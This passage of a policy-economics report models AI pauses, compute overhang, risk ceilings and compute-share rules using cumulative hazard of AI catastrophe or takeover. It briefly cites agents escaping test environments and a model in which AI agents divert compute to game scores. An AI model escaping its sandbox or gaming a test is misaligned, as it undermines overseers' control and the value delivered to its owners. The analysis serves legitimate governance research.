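Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one of the best counterexamples themselves. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, but safety measures improve independently of technology and divide the hazard by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain. Acceleration is harmful here because safety doesn't speed up with technology. This may describe AI fairly well if laws, institutions and human understanding of the models need a certain number of years to develop, however capable the models are.

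For the same reason, their argument applies to speeding up all technologies evenly. Speeding up AI alone could bring the dangers forward without the defences. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that societies care more about safety as they grow richer, but concludes that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth. It suggests directing effort to other goals instead of slowing science, and says several years of this could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

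Another objection is that no planner is in charge. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter argued that countries build dangerous technology because they fear conquest by rivals, and that this fear doesn't fade as they grow richer. Countries would then spend their wealth on weapons as well as safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy failures can reverse their result if they are extreme enough.

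The danger may also be low today and much higher in the near future. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argued that stagnation might then be better than climbing the "risk mountain". If getting over the mountain carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and the present hazard is 0.1 percent a year, stagnation has the lower cumulative risk for about 360 years. A temporary pause only postpones the climb, though, so unless it makes the climb safer, it adds the risk from the years spent waiting. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades could still prefer the pause, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

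*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier solo version, found some common objections to the paper weak and others strong. It concluded that the paper shouldn't change readers' views much, even though Trammell contributed to the critique. The later versions add step hazard and more general results, which answer some of the points the critique may have targeted, but they still depend on how well governments respond.

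### The same accounting for AI

Gan applies this accounting to a much shorter period, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Capability $F$ runs from 0 to 1 over the period. If development never stops completely and safety research adds no protection, the cumulative hazard is

$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,t'(F)\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF,$$

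where $t'(F)$ is the time spent per unit of capability. In words, the total is the state hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels, plus the step hazard of all the advances. Speed appears only in the state part. A pause adds the state hazard of the current model for each month it lasts.

Suppose there are two levels of model, with a state hazard of 0.002 a month at level 1 and 0.05 a month at level 2. At full speed, developers spend 12 months at level 1 and three at level 2, so the state hazard adds up to $12 \times 0.002 + 3 \times 0.05 = 0.174$. Suppose also that the advance to level 2 has a step hazard of 0.1 and the advance beyond it 0.3, after which the danger ends. The total hazard is then 0.574, and the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.574}$, or 44 percent.

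| Plan | Months at level 1 | Months at level 2 | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 3 | 0.174 | 0.4 | 44% |
| Half speed throughout | 24 | 6 | 0.348 | 0.4 | 53% |
| 12-month pause at level 1 | 24 | 3 | 0.198 | 0.4 | 45% |
| 12-month pause at level 1, then faster progress | 24 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.4 | 42% |
| 12-month pause at level 2 | 12 | 15 | 0.774 | 0.4 | 69% |

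Twelve months at level 1 add less risk than one month at level 2. A twelve-month pause at level 1 therefore adds little risk, and it lowers the total if it shortens the time at level 2 by even a month. The same pause at level 2 adds far more risk in this example, because it keeps developers at a level where the current model is already dangerous.

### If safety research achieves nothing

Most arguments for a pause rely on safety research making later models less dangerous. Gan also considers the case where that research provides no protection, which isolates the effect of timing.

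The scenario takes its main inputs from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Gan assumes that half of the danger is state hazard, that three quarters of it falls in the last three months, and that a company's compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so research can resume twice as fast after a year of waiting.

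A limit that cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of the company's compute delays completion from month 18 to month 30. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent, because the company spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, while the step hazard doesn't change.

Gan also tests a rule under which researchers may use only models at least 21 months old to help build new ones. This raises the chance by 16.8 points because it slows research most near the end, when state hazard is highest. Moving compute from customers to useless safety research has no effect.

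A 12-month pause at the start has the opposite effect from the limit. The company waits with its least dangerous model, whose state hazard is only 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 0.028. Its chips keep accumulating, so when research resumes, it passes through each later level faster. This avoids 0.201 of state hazard, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. The company finishes only about five months late.

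The whole benefit comes from the chips accumulated during the pause. If the company's compute had stayed constant during the pause and then followed its original path, the pause would have added 0.028 with no offsetting reduction, raising the chance by 0.7 points.

The table applies Gan's formula to pauses that start at different times.

| Start of the 12-month pause | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
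|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | −4.7 points |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | +7.7 points |

The risk a pause avoids changes little with its start date, but the risk added by waiting rises about twentyfold. A pause that starts after month 12.8 therefore raises risk overall. This is awkward for a regulator, because political support for a pause may be strongest after the models have become visibly dangerous.

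These effects keep the same direction under some changes to the inputs. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the limit on research raises the chance of catastrophe by 1.7 points, the early pause lowers it by 2.3, and a pause stops helping after month 30. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the upper end of the AI researcher survey medians that Gan cites, the same formulas show the limit raising the chance by about 1.6 points and the early pause lowering it by about 1.2.

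The sizes deserve little trust. Gan's working paper is unreviewed, and Gan calls its magnitudes judgments, not estimates. Nobody has measured the state hazard of any AI model, or knows how much of the danger comes from having a model and how much from building the next one. If nearly all of it were step hazard, neither the limit nor the pause would make much difference when safety research fails. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends on completion. If it doesn't, the sum has to include the later danger.

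### Compute overhang

Gan's early pause reduces risk because chips accumulate while the company waits. Many people see the same accumulation as a reason not to pause, because it creates a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that would allow sudden fast progress once a limit is lifted. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project fears that chips left idle during a pause agreed between countries could set off a very rapid advance afterwards. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

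The overhang could grow quickly. If the world's stock of chips kept growing about 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, it would be almost seven times as large after a two-year pause on training. Effective compute would grow by more if researchers kept finding better methods. After the pause, developers could make a jump in one training run that would otherwise have taken several, leaving less time to study intermediate models.

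The disagreement is largely about $\zeta$. Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, and notes that faster progress after a pause could add risk if hazard rises more steeply. In Gan's scenario, after an early 12-month pause, research runs about twice as fast as it otherwise would at the first levels and about 1.35 times as fast at the last. If step hazard rises with the square of speed, and full speed is as dangerous as before, the faster research adds about 0.29 of step hazard. This outweighs the saving, so the pause raises the chance of catastrophe by about 2.7 points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The limit on research still raises the chance, but by about 1.6 points instead of 5.4, because slower steps are now safer. The limit is then less harmful than the early pause, which raises the chance of catastrophe once $\zeta$ exceeds about 1.6.

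No evidence settles how large $\zeta$ is for AI. A value above 1 is plausible if developers learn from watching each model for a while before building the next. It is less plausible for a danger that appears only at a certain level of capability, no matter how slowly developers reach that level.

A regulator could avoid the burst by keeping limits on research compute after the pause, so that development resumes at its old pace. This would remove the extra step hazard, but also the reduction in state hazard. If safety research achieved nothing, the company would be left with the small loss from waiting.

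The size of the overhang also depends on who owns the chips and what they do with them. Gan assumes compute grows at the same rate under any rule, but companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train stronger models, which would shrink both the overhang and the saving. They might also buy more, hoping to be first when the limit ends. A company whose chips served paying customers during the pause would have to take them away from those customers before using them for research. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock of chips, instead of fourfold, as in Gan's scenario, a year's wait would raise research speed 1.6-fold instead of twofold.

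Accumulated chips also make a pause between rival countries harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower who agree to pause development. The follower could secretly break the agreement, and as its compute grows, it would need less time to reach the leader's frozen frontier, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the two can sustain cooperation through month 18.9. Limiting the growth of chips as well as their use in research would let them cooperate for longer.

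## A monthly risk ceiling: safety knowledge as a second stock

The pauses discussed so far made catastrophe less likely only by letting chips accumulate. But people usually want to slow AI down so that safety researchers can use the extra months to make later models less dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four ways for the US government to give them that time.

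| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They can still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run models |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for outside customers, 25 percent for safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are least dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Researchers may use only models trained at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to recognise AI research in a model's activity |
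| Risk ceiling | Each company may create at most 1 percent existential risk a month | Everything depends on the assessors' judgement |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option, then choose either the minimum shares or the rule about older models as it worked towards the risk ceiling. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its own models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

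### A limit on danger itself

Under the risk ceiling, outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees would estimate how much risk the company will create over a coming period, and the government would require that risk to stay below a limit. A company with good evidence of safety could advance quickly. The ceiling would also reward precautions that a limit on compute doesn't, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model that tried to pass its own goals on to its successor.

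The 1 percent figure comes from an example that assumes 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI, rough inputs that Gan's scenario borrowed. The AI Futures Project thought a risk ceiling could reduce this chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or about 0.95 percent a month for each of three companies over 18 months. Over 30 months, the monthly rate for each company would be under 0.6 percent.

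Either figure is enormous by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month, converted to an hourly rate, is almost 14,000 times that limit, and the event is far worse than a plane crash.

### How safety knowledge lowers the hazard

Gan used the same inputs to ask whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a limit on delay. The answer depends on a second stock, safety knowledge, which consists of methods for aligning models with their developers' intentions, examining how they work and testing them. Chips and algorithms make AI more powerful as they accumulate, while safety knowledge makes it less dangerous. If $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard becomes

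$$\left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The terms in brackets are the state hazard and step hazard defined earlier. Each increase of 0.69 in $S$ halves both, because $e^{-0.69}$ is about one half. An increase of 1.39 divides them by four.

In Gan's scenario, a company that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research adds 0.086 to $S$ each month, which lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. After 18 months, $S$ is 1.55, and the hazard is a little over a fifth of what it would be without that research.

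Devoting more compute to safety speeds up learning, but less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, because companies also learn by studying the models they already run. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Moving from 5 to 100 percent of compute, a 20-fold increase, therefore makes learning $0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{20} \approx 2.7$ times as fast.

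Gan got the 8.3 percent figure by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that a slower approach would leave a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. He treated that approach as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant and safety research continuing at its usual rate. The pause adds 1.03 to $S$, which lowers the cumulative hazard of the following 18 months from 1.386 to 0.493. The hazard during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

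### The shortest time in which a company could comply

The ceiling in this scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. At full speed, the hazard passes this level in month 13 and reaches 1.20 a month by the end. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could otherwise overtake the leader. Development may therefore take at most 30 months.

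Gan finds the minimum compliance time in four steps:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. $S$ therefore has to reach at least $\ln 57 \approx 4.05$, which is 5.8 halvings.
2. With all compute in safety research, $S$ grows by about 0.236 a month, so one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. Reaching 4.05 takes at least $4.05/0.236 \approx 17.2$ months.
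4. The deadline allows 30 months, so the promises may be compatible. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, however, the minimum is 34 months and they are not.

If safety research is less than $17.2/30 \approx 0.57$ times as productive as assumed, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule, whether companies pause, slow down or change the order of their research. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is almost useless, it can't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected hazard.

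The calculation favors the regulator because it assumes the company can spend all its compute on safety for 30 months and still build the final model, and because it ignores the step hazard of reaching that model.

The 17-month minimum is also sensitive to the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent. If the guess had been 50 percent, refitting Gan's model with the same ceiling would raise the minimum to about 22 months. At 60 percent, the minimum would be more than 31 months, and the two promises would be incompatible even at the assumed productivity.

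### Learn, then replay

Gan also describes a policy that does keep both promises if safety research is productive enough. The company stops making its models more capable for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late.

This is possible because compute quadruples during the year of waiting. At full speed, the company would have used half of its compute for capability research. A year later, that amount is only an eighth of its compute, so the company can follow the original path and still put the remaining seven eighths into safety.

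The policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At that level, $S$ grows by 1.96 during the year of learning and by 2.78 during the replay, for a total of 4.74. This is more than the 4.05 in the first step above because the company is developing at full pace, which makes the step hazard as large as the state hazard at the last milestone. The total hazard is therefore twice as large, and $S$ must grow enough to halve it one more time.

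The chance of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This slightly understates the gain, because the 75 percent assumes that safety research is as productive as in the scenario. If it were less productive, full speed would be more dangerous.

This leaves customers with no services for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years but only 13 percent of the five-year total, because the company's compute keeps growing and most of the five-year value comes late. Customers lose less under less demanding versions.

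| After the learning period | Months of learning | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute goes to safety | 12 | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Safety gets its usual 5 percent | 12 | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 40 percent goes to safety, 39 percent to customers | 7.5 | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

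The second version breaks the ceiling even if safety research is as productive as assumed. The third is the cheapest version that stays under the ceiling at that productivity, but it breaks the ceiling if productivity is any lower. Evidence that ruled out low productivity would therefore save customers about two thirds of the cost of the guarantee.

### A ceiling compared with fixed shares of compute

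A regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is faces a choice like the one between a tax and a cap. A risk ceiling resembles a cap because it fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary, with companies whose safety research is unproductive waiting longer to comply. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety research resembles a tax. The speed of development depends on how much compute goes into it, so the requirement fixes when each level of capability arrives, while the danger varies with how much the safety research achieves.

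Gan compared the ceiling with the fixed shares at several levels of productivity. Under the ceiling, a company slows down just enough to stay at the limit and moves the freed compute into safety research. Under the fixed shares, 25 percent of compute goes to safety and 7.7 percent to capability research. The table rescales the danger so that full speed always carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

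| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Chance of catastrophe under fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

The delays behave as the parallel suggests, but the ceiling limits danger much less than its name implies. At the assumed productivity, the company reaches the ceiling in month 13 and stays there until month 30. Those 17 months at 0.0492 a month add a cumulative hazard of 0.83, which is most of the total. When research is less productive, the company spends longer at the ceiling.

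A monthly ceiling limits a flow, the hazard in each month, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the total over all months. A company that ran at this ceiling for the full 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan suggests a budget for cumulative hazard as an alternative, which would limit the total directly but have the same problem with the deadline.

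The ceiling's poor result depends on how the company complies. Learn-then-replay satisfies the same ceiling and leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity, because the company builds up safety knowledge well before it needs it. A ceiling gives companies little reason to build up that knowledge early. The AI Futures Project itself warned that its assessments might reward low risk in the near term without encouraging long-run safety research.

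The results also depend on when safety research is most productive. The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling partly because it slows development late, when more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's basic scenario assumes no such help. If the productivity of safety research triples over the period, and both rules use a year of delay, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe by 65 points and the fixed shares lower it by 63. If safety research benefits from the growing amount of compute as well as its share, the reductions are 74 points for the ceiling and 71 for the fixed shares. The much larger advantage of fixed shares in the basic scenario therefore depends on the assumption that AI won't help with safety research, which many AI researchers would dispute.

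Fixed shares don't completely determine the dates either, because companies might respond to the rule by buying more or fewer chips. If they bought fewer, the link between compute and capabilities in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that the delay would be longer than planned.

### If the danger is smaller

A full-speed risk of 75 percent is high compared with most estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different periods and outcomes, but the scenario still seems to be near the pessimistic end.

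Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and found the same two limits on productivity, 0.57 and 0.69. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so the final model was always 57 times over the ceiling. A regulator would more likely choose a ceiling and keep it. With the ceiling at its original level, Gan's formula gives much shorter minimum times.

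| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Ceiling lowered in proportion | Minimum time if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 a month | 17.2 months |
| 25% | 0.0102 a month | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 0.0037 a month | 6.2 months |
| 5% | 0.0018 a month | 3.2 months |

At 5 percent, the two promises would be compatible even if safety research were only about a tenth as productive as assumed. A given ceiling is easier to promise when AI is less dangerous, but the promise is also worth less.

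In a slower transition, where the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18 and Gan refits the rest of the scenario, learn-then-replay works at a productivity as low as 0.59. But customers lose 43 percent of their services over five years, because they receive nothing until month 48.

### If knowledge doesn't carry over to stronger models

Learning first helps only if what researchers discover about today's model still applies to a much stronger one. A method for detecting deception in a model that reasons in readable English may fail on one that doesn't. In that case, safety knowledge would lose value as models change rather than as time passes, unlike most of the stocks in this report. It would lose nothing during a pause but a lot during a rapid advance.

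Gan tested this by letting half of the knowledge disappear between the first and last models. With that loss, the version of learn-then-replay that puts all spare compute into safety needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even if safety research is as productive as assumed.

The best time to pause can also change. In the basic scenario, a company that moves its capability research compute to safety for 12 months lowers risk the most by starting immediately, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of the safety knowledge fades and research on stronger models is up to three times as productive, the best start is in month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, so the timing of the pause matters much less than whether the company pauses.

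A ceiling limits the choice further, since a late pause can't undo an earlier breach. Under the same assumptions, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps risk within the scenario's ceiling. With a ceiling three times as high, the company would have to start the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it started earlier, it would learn too little to protect the final models, and if it started later, it would already have exceeded the ceiling.

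There is little evidence on how productive safety research is, and according to Gan, nobody has measured how much it reduces hazard. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models make the research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they can use. The AI Futures Project recommends a trial that requires companies to spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on published safety research. The trial could show what extra compute achieves, but estimating how much the published results lower the chance of catastrophe would still take judgement.

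### How much delay a rival allows

Gan's model has a 12-month deadline but no rival. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimated the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy.

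The two estimates lead to very different results. By Gan's formulas, learn-then-replay would work down to a productivity of about 0.64 if the deadline were 14 months instead of 12. If the deadline were six months, it would need a productivity of at least 0.91, and no policy could keep both promises at a productivity below 0.72.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power, roughly nine times China's, and that this advantage will increasingly speed up research as AI systems do more of the work. He considers several ways this could fail, for example if China pooled its compute and the United States could not, or if export controls on chips failed. If he is right, the United States could slow its frontier AI development more easily than a 12-month deadline suggests.

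### Measuring a hazard that nobody has seen

A ceiling on pollution works because inspectors can measure emissions. Assessors of existential risk would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experience would correct their mistakes only slowly. If the limit were 1 percent a month and a company's true hazard were 5 percent, the company would still have a 55 percent chance of going a year without a catastrophe, compared with 89 percent for a company at the limit. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that a company was complying.

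Near misses, such as agents escaping from test environments, would give assessors more evidence. The evaluator METR already publishes a Frontier Risk Report, to which AI companies contribute voluntarily, but the AI Futures Project notes that the report contains no numerical estimates of risk.

Assessors' errors also affect how much safety research companies have to do. If assessors put the hazard at half its true value, a company could stop one halving short. It would do about three months less all-out safety research and be at twice the permitted danger. Companies would have good reason to argue for lower estimates, and the AI Futures Project expects them to press the assessors hard. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute would apply to every company equally, and breaches would be easier to prove.

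The AI Futures Project's more detailed proposal, from November 2026, relies on compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to log everything their chips do and publish how they divide their compute, with outside auditors checking the figures. They would then limit the share used to make models more capable, which is 64 percent in their example of an unrestricted company. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such reports, including plans that don't mention compute, because a company could otherwise continue forbidden research on unmonitored chips.

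Compute is easier to measure than existential risk, but it is still hard to measure. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think they could keep the error to about 6 percent. Much of the difficulty is in classifying research, so they count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety.

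Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. In Gan's terms, they would fix the delay and accept whatever danger remained.

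Any of these rules would also need a legal basis. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation. A commenter on its blog objected that no existing law explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability, and that Congress is unlikely to pass one in time.

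## Taxes and caps compared across the cases

Weitzman's rule compares a tax and a cap on one quantity at a time, so it doesn't settle which is better for AI as a whole. The table lists the main stocks and flows in AI, with carbon dioxide for comparison, and shows whether the theory tends to favor a tax or a cap for each. The last column is tentative because it depends on how danger rises, which is where the evidence is weakest.

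| What accumulates or flows | Share lost each year | Recent growth | Can a regulator shrink it? | How danger rises | What the theory favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.83 percent | 3 percent a year in 1998 | Only by waiting | Gently, with possible thresholds | A tax, or a near tie if cost shocks last |
| AI chips in use | 17 to 33 percent once growth stops | About 2.6-fold a year | Yes, by switching them off | Unknown, depends on use | A tax if each chip adds similar danger, a cap near a known threshold |
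| Algorithms | Almost none | Threefold a year or more | No | They make every chip more powerful | A compute cap that shrinks, or a compute tax that rises |
| Released weights | Almost none, though defences can reduce the harm | Open models follow closed ones within months | No | In jumps, when a release adds a new capability | Approval of each release |
| Training runs | All | Largest runs about fivefold a year | Yes | Mostly with the most capable run | A cap on run size, or permission for each run |
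| Private models in service | All, if the developer switches them off | Limited by the supply of chips | Yes | With capability and number of copies | A tax on use for gradual harms, with a power to suspend |
| Dependence on AI | Probably little | Not measured | Slowly | Gently, until institutions can't absorb a shock | An early tax, then a cap near the threshold |
| Safety knowledge | Little in a pause, more as models change | Not measured | The aim is to increase it | It lowers other dangers | A minimum share of compute, or a subsidy |

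A regulator can only influence additions to the stock of algorithms and released weights. The harm from a mistake then depends on how long the extra stock remains harmful.

### How long a mistake lasts

Newell and Pizer's persistence factor measures this. The values below are illustrations calculated from assumed decay rates and a 5 percent discount rate, not findings about AI. The damage slope is constant in every row except released weights, where defences reduce it. The last column shows how steep damage can be before a cap becomes better than a tax, if cost surprises in different years are unrelated.

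| Example | Share lost each year | Persistence factor | A tax is better if the damage slope is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that ends when a model is switched off | 100 percent | 1 | 100 percent of the cost slope |
| Chips, with a fifth retired each year | 20 percent | 2.6 | 39 percent |
| Released weights, with harm falling 5 percent a month | 0 | 2.1 | 49 percent |
| Methods, or weights whose harm never falls | 0 | 21 | 5 percent |

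If defences improve that quickly, a file that lasts forever has a lower factor than a chip. The 5 percent limit for methods probably favours a tax too much, because a new training method causes an unexpected, lasting change in costs, and its effects build up from year to year.

The factor is also sensitive to growth in the damage slope. With no decay, it rises from 21 to 42 if the slope grows 2.5 percent a year, and to 105 if it grows 4 percent. At 5 percent or more, each future year counts at least as much as the present one, so the factor has no finite value and a cap is better.

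Chips lose value faster, so the factor for chips stays finite until the damage slope grows by about 64 percent a year. Better algorithms could push growth well past that rate. Suppose danger depends on effective compute, and algorithms triple the effective compute of each chip every year. A surplus chip then adds three times as much effective compute as it did a year earlier, and marginal damage also rises three times as fast with each chip, so the damage slope grows ninefold a year. Even if a fifth of the chips are retired annually, the factor reaches 37 after three years and keeps rising.

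Danger can't grow ninefold a year for long, so 37 is not a forecast. But the factor of 2.6 is correct only if a surplus chip is no more dangerous next year than it is now. When methods are improving quickly, a mistake about the number of chips may matter for much longer than the chips' short lives suggest.

### Two slopes that nobody has measured

The persistence factor only multiplies the damage slope $b$, and the regulator still has to compare the result with the cost slope $c$. For AI, estimating $b$ would mean finding out how much one more unit of compute adds to expected harm, and how that amount changes as compute grows. Estimating $c$ would mean finding out how much the value of the next unit of compute rises as companies give up more of it. No published estimate of either slope seems to exist.

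Economic models therefore assume the slopes. In Gan's model, the monthly value of AI services to customers rises with the square root of the compute that serves them. Customers lose 5 percent of the original value when compute is cut by the first tenth, and 13 percent when it is cut from 20 percent of its original level to 10 percent. The cost of each further cut therefore rises slowly under mild limits and steeply under severe ones. If real costs looked like this, a small error in a mild tax would cause a large swing in quantity, which favours a cap, while a tax would look better for very deep cuts. But Gan chose the square root so that customers would prefer steady services, and did not base it on measurements.

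*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, comes closest to quantifying the problem. In its model, firms install computing capacity and hand control of it to AI agents, which divert some of it to a task that earns them a score but earns their owners nothing, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. More diversion across the economy raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Each investor takes that chance as given, so the loss is an externality.

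Market prices restrain the agents to some extent. If the agents divert capacity from useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. Because the agents also value profit, they then have less reason to divert more. The chance of a common loss weakens this restraint because it reduces expected profit but not the agents' score.

In an economy with one sector, investors may install too much capacity, and a small coordinated cut can make people better off. With two sectors, a charge on each unit of capacity may raise or lower welfare depending on which sector pays it. In Pinter's example, more AI capacity in a sector that makes devices increases diversion there. It also makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so the agents in the software sector do more useful work, and total diversion falls. A uniform tax on chips would charge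 both sectors the same rate despite this difference.

Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values for the one-sector model. Their central answers implied that agents divert relatively little for now and that the risk of a common loss adds little to this diversion, but their adverse scenarios implied much greater losses. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and says that proper estimates would need careful statistical work. AI models' answers about how often AI agents misbehave are also weak evidence. The paper is mainly about whether firms invest too much in capacity, so even good parameter values wouldn't provide the two slopes in Weitzman's rule.

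### The damage curve of a single catastrophe

Nobody has measured $b$, but its possible form is limited because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. If the cumulative hazard is $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$, which can never exceed 1. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, can do more harm every year without any obvious limit.

The same addition to the hazard therefore raises the chance of catastrophe less when the total is already high. Raising $H$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 8.6 percentage points, while raising it from 1.386, where the chance is already 75 percent, to 1.486 adds only 2.4 points.

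If every large training run adds a hazard of 0.01, the first run adds 1.0 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe and the tenth adds 0.91. Marginal damage falls only slightly from run to run, so Weitzman's rule favours a tax for any upward-sloping cost curve. The hundredth run adds only 0.37 points, because there is a 63 percent chance that one of the first 99 has already caused the catastrophe.

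The fall in marginal damage applies only to runs that the regulator has to decide on together. If the first 99 runs have passed safely and pose no continuing danger, the hundredth again adds 1.0 point, so the fall is no reason to tax it less. A regulator who revises the rule every year, and allows only a few runs a year, faces a nearly flat marginal damage curve every time.

The curve rises only if hazard per unit climbs fast enough. Let $H(q)$ be the cumulative hazard from a quantity $q$ of AI activity, and $D$ the damage of the catastrophe. Expected damage is $D\,(1-e^{-H(q)})$, and the slope of marginal damage is

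$$b = D\,e^{-H}\left[H'' - (H')^2\right],$$

where $H'$ is the hazard added by one more unit and $H''$ is how much that hazard increases from one unit to the next. If every unit is equally dangerous, $H''$ is zero and $b$ is negative. A cap can be better only if each unit is sufficiently more dangerous than the one before.

Many researchers expect danger to climb in this way as AI becomes more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same scenario as Gan, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent and three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale. The first half then adds 29 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and the second adds 46. If the total chance were 10 percent with the hazard divided the same way, the halves would add 2.6 and 7.4 points. The rise is proportionally steeper when the total is low,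 because the 100 percent limit hardly matters.

A sudden danger doesn't necessarily make the expected marginal damage curve steep, because the regulator may not know where the danger begins. Suppose a catastrophe is certain once AI developers use more than some threshold amount of compute, and that threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 units. Each unit adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so the curve is as flat as if the danger were gradual. If tests narrow the threshold to between 6 and 7 units, the first six units add nothing and the seventh adds 100 percentage points. A cap at 6 is then far better than a tax. Better evidence about where the danger begins can therefore strengthen the case for a cap.

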